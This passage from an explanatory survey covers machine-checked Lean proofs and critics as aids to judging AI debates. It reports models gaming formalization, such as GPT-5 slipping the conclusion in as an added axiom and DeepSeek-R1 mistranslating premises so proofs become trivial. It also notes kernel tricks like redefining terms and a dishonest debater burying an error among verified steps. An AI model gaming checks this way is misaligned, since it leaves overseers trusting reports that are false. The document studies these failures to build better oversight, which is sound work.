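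Ordinary reasoning is harder to translate because there is no library of agreed definitions. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on this task in April 2026, using 303 logic problems written in English. The models had to turn the premises into axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then prove or refute it. When they did all of this in one pass, between 87 and 99 per cent of their Lean files compiled, and the researchers found no systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof, even when a hint encouraged them to depart from the literal text.

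Two different problems appeared when the models had to finalize the translation in a first step and write the proof in a second. GPT-5 added axioms that weren't among the premises in 107 of 909 attempts, and more than half of the added axioms were the conclusion it was meant to prove. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first step. In one problem, a premise gave the place where somebody had won, while the conclusion was about the event they had won. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it gave the event, which made the premise identical to the conclusion and the proof trivial.

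A program can detect an added axiom by comparing the files from the two steps, but not the mistranslated premise, because the resulting file is consistent and the proof is valid. A model that Kim and colleagues used to judge the translations also missed some errors. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. A critic could help by putting the English phrase next to its translation and pointing to the one word that had changed. The judge would then only have to decide whether that word was translated correctly, though this would still require interpreting prose.

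### The wrong step and the wrong meaning

Debaters may want to use Lean to check an argument already written in prose. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can give a misleading result. One is a locality mismatch, where Lean checks the wrong step. Suppose someone argues that *n* is even, so *n*² is a multiple of 8, so *n*² is a multiple of 4. The middle claim is false, since 2² is 4. But if Lean checks only whether the last claim follows from the first, the check will pass, because the square of every even number is a multiple of 4.

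The other is a semantic mismatch, where Lean checks the right step but the translation changes its meaning. If the translation of the middle claim has "multiple of 4" instead of "multiple of 8", Lean will accept the false step.

FaithSieve splits a proof into small steps, has a language model pick out the suspicious ones, and translates these into Lean. The model then scores how faithful each translation is:

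score = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning

Each part is scored from 0 to 1. If the premises score 1, the conclusion 0.25 and the overall meaning 0.8, the combined score is 0.4. If the combined score is too low, the system revises the translation instead of relying on Lean's result.

With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 81.43 per cent of 350 olympiad-style proofs. The same model scored 72.29 per cent when it judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5 and 75.0 per cent. Some of the gain may come from doing more work on each proof. Anyone can recheck the Lean proof of an individual step, but the final answer still depends on the judgement of a language model, which chooses the steps and scores the translations.

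Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIProver*, divide the work explicitly. A translated proof has to meet four requirements:

- Lean accepts it.
- It has no gaps.
- Its theorem states exactly what the original theorem stated.
- It follows the original argument.

Lean checks the first two. A judge has to check the last two, because they involve a comparison with ordinary language. Jana and colleagues cite a test in which the best system's research-level statements compiled 61.8 per cent of the time but had the right meaning only 11.2 per cent of the time, so fewer than one in five of the statements that compiled were faithful.

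The model's training rewards reflect this difference, giving 0.30 for a complete proof of the wrong theorem and more than 0.90 for a complete proof of the right one. The share of research-level theorems and proofs that the system translated with the right meaning in at least one of four attempts rose from 15.7 to 36.7 per cent. Adding AIProver to the coding agent Claude Code raised the share from 41.9 to 79.8 per cent. An overseer with four translations and no answer key would still have to work out which, if any, had the right meaning.

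Two techniques make that easier. One is to translate the Lean version back into prose. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) does this for students' proofs, so that students who can't read Lean can see how the system interpreted each step. The other is to test definitions by proving simple facts about them, as a system called Theo does, according to *Turing Agent* (2026). For example, if a definition of "prime" accidentally included 1, an attempt to prove that 1 is not prime would fail.

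### Critics and machine checks in one system

Few systems combine an opposing debater with checks of this kind. The experiment on training models to write legal arguments combined the two, but the adversary brought no measurable benefit. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes a setup closer to a proposer and a critic. One model writes a Lean proof, and once the proof passes the automatic checks, a second model reviews it without seeing how the first model produced it. If the reviewer rejects the proof, the first model revises it.

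The reviewer and the automatic checks look for tricks that the kernel allows. For instance, a file could redefine "greatest element of a set" to mean any element of the set, which would make the theorem much easier to prove without changing its wording. The system accepts a proof only if the reviewer approves the same file that passes the checks, and it uses a digital fingerprint to identify the file.

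On 100 tasks that involved proving properties of software, Lwin's system raised GPT-5.6 Sol's successes from 93 to 100 when the model used little reasoning. Under stricter rules about axioms, they rose from 82 to 88. With a different model, the system also solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, and the reviewer approved all but ten of the proofs in the first round. Lwin did not test how much the reviewer contributed. Because the benchmarks supplied the theorems in Lean, the results also don't show whether a reviewer can catch a bad translation from prose.

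*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) proposes using debate more sparingly. Programs first check everything that has an exact test. A language model reviews the rest, and the system uses debate only if it is unsure. A person decides whatever debate doesn't settle. The paper restricts debate because of an earlier finding that debating confident predictions introduced doubts without improving accuracy.

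### Questions that still need a judge of prose

Machine checks work best for mathematics, programming with exact specifications, and calculations on data that both sides accept. In many other debates, they can settle part of the question. If the debaters disagree about whether a drug works, a computer can rerun the analysis of the published trials, but it can't determine whether those trials are a fair sample.

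A forecast can eventually be checked, but only after the verdict. A debater who predicts a recession next year can show that a certain pattern in the data preceded seven of the last eight recessions, and anyone can check that count. But whether next year will resemble those cases is a matter of judgement. In a debate about values, such as whether faster buses justify slower ambulances, there may be no later event that settles the question.

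Research judgement has the same difficulty. A program can recompute an experiment's statistics but can't determine whether the experiment was worth doing or whether its design overlooked another explanation. Elasky and colleagues hope critics will help with questions like these by pointing out hidden assumptions, but they tested only tasks whose answers a program could check.

When a machine can check only some steps of an argument, the checked steps may make the unchecked ones seem more reliable than they are. A dishonest debater can have nine correct calculations verified and put the error in the tenth step, which interprets the calculations. The judge has to assess that step as carefully as if the other nine had not been verified.
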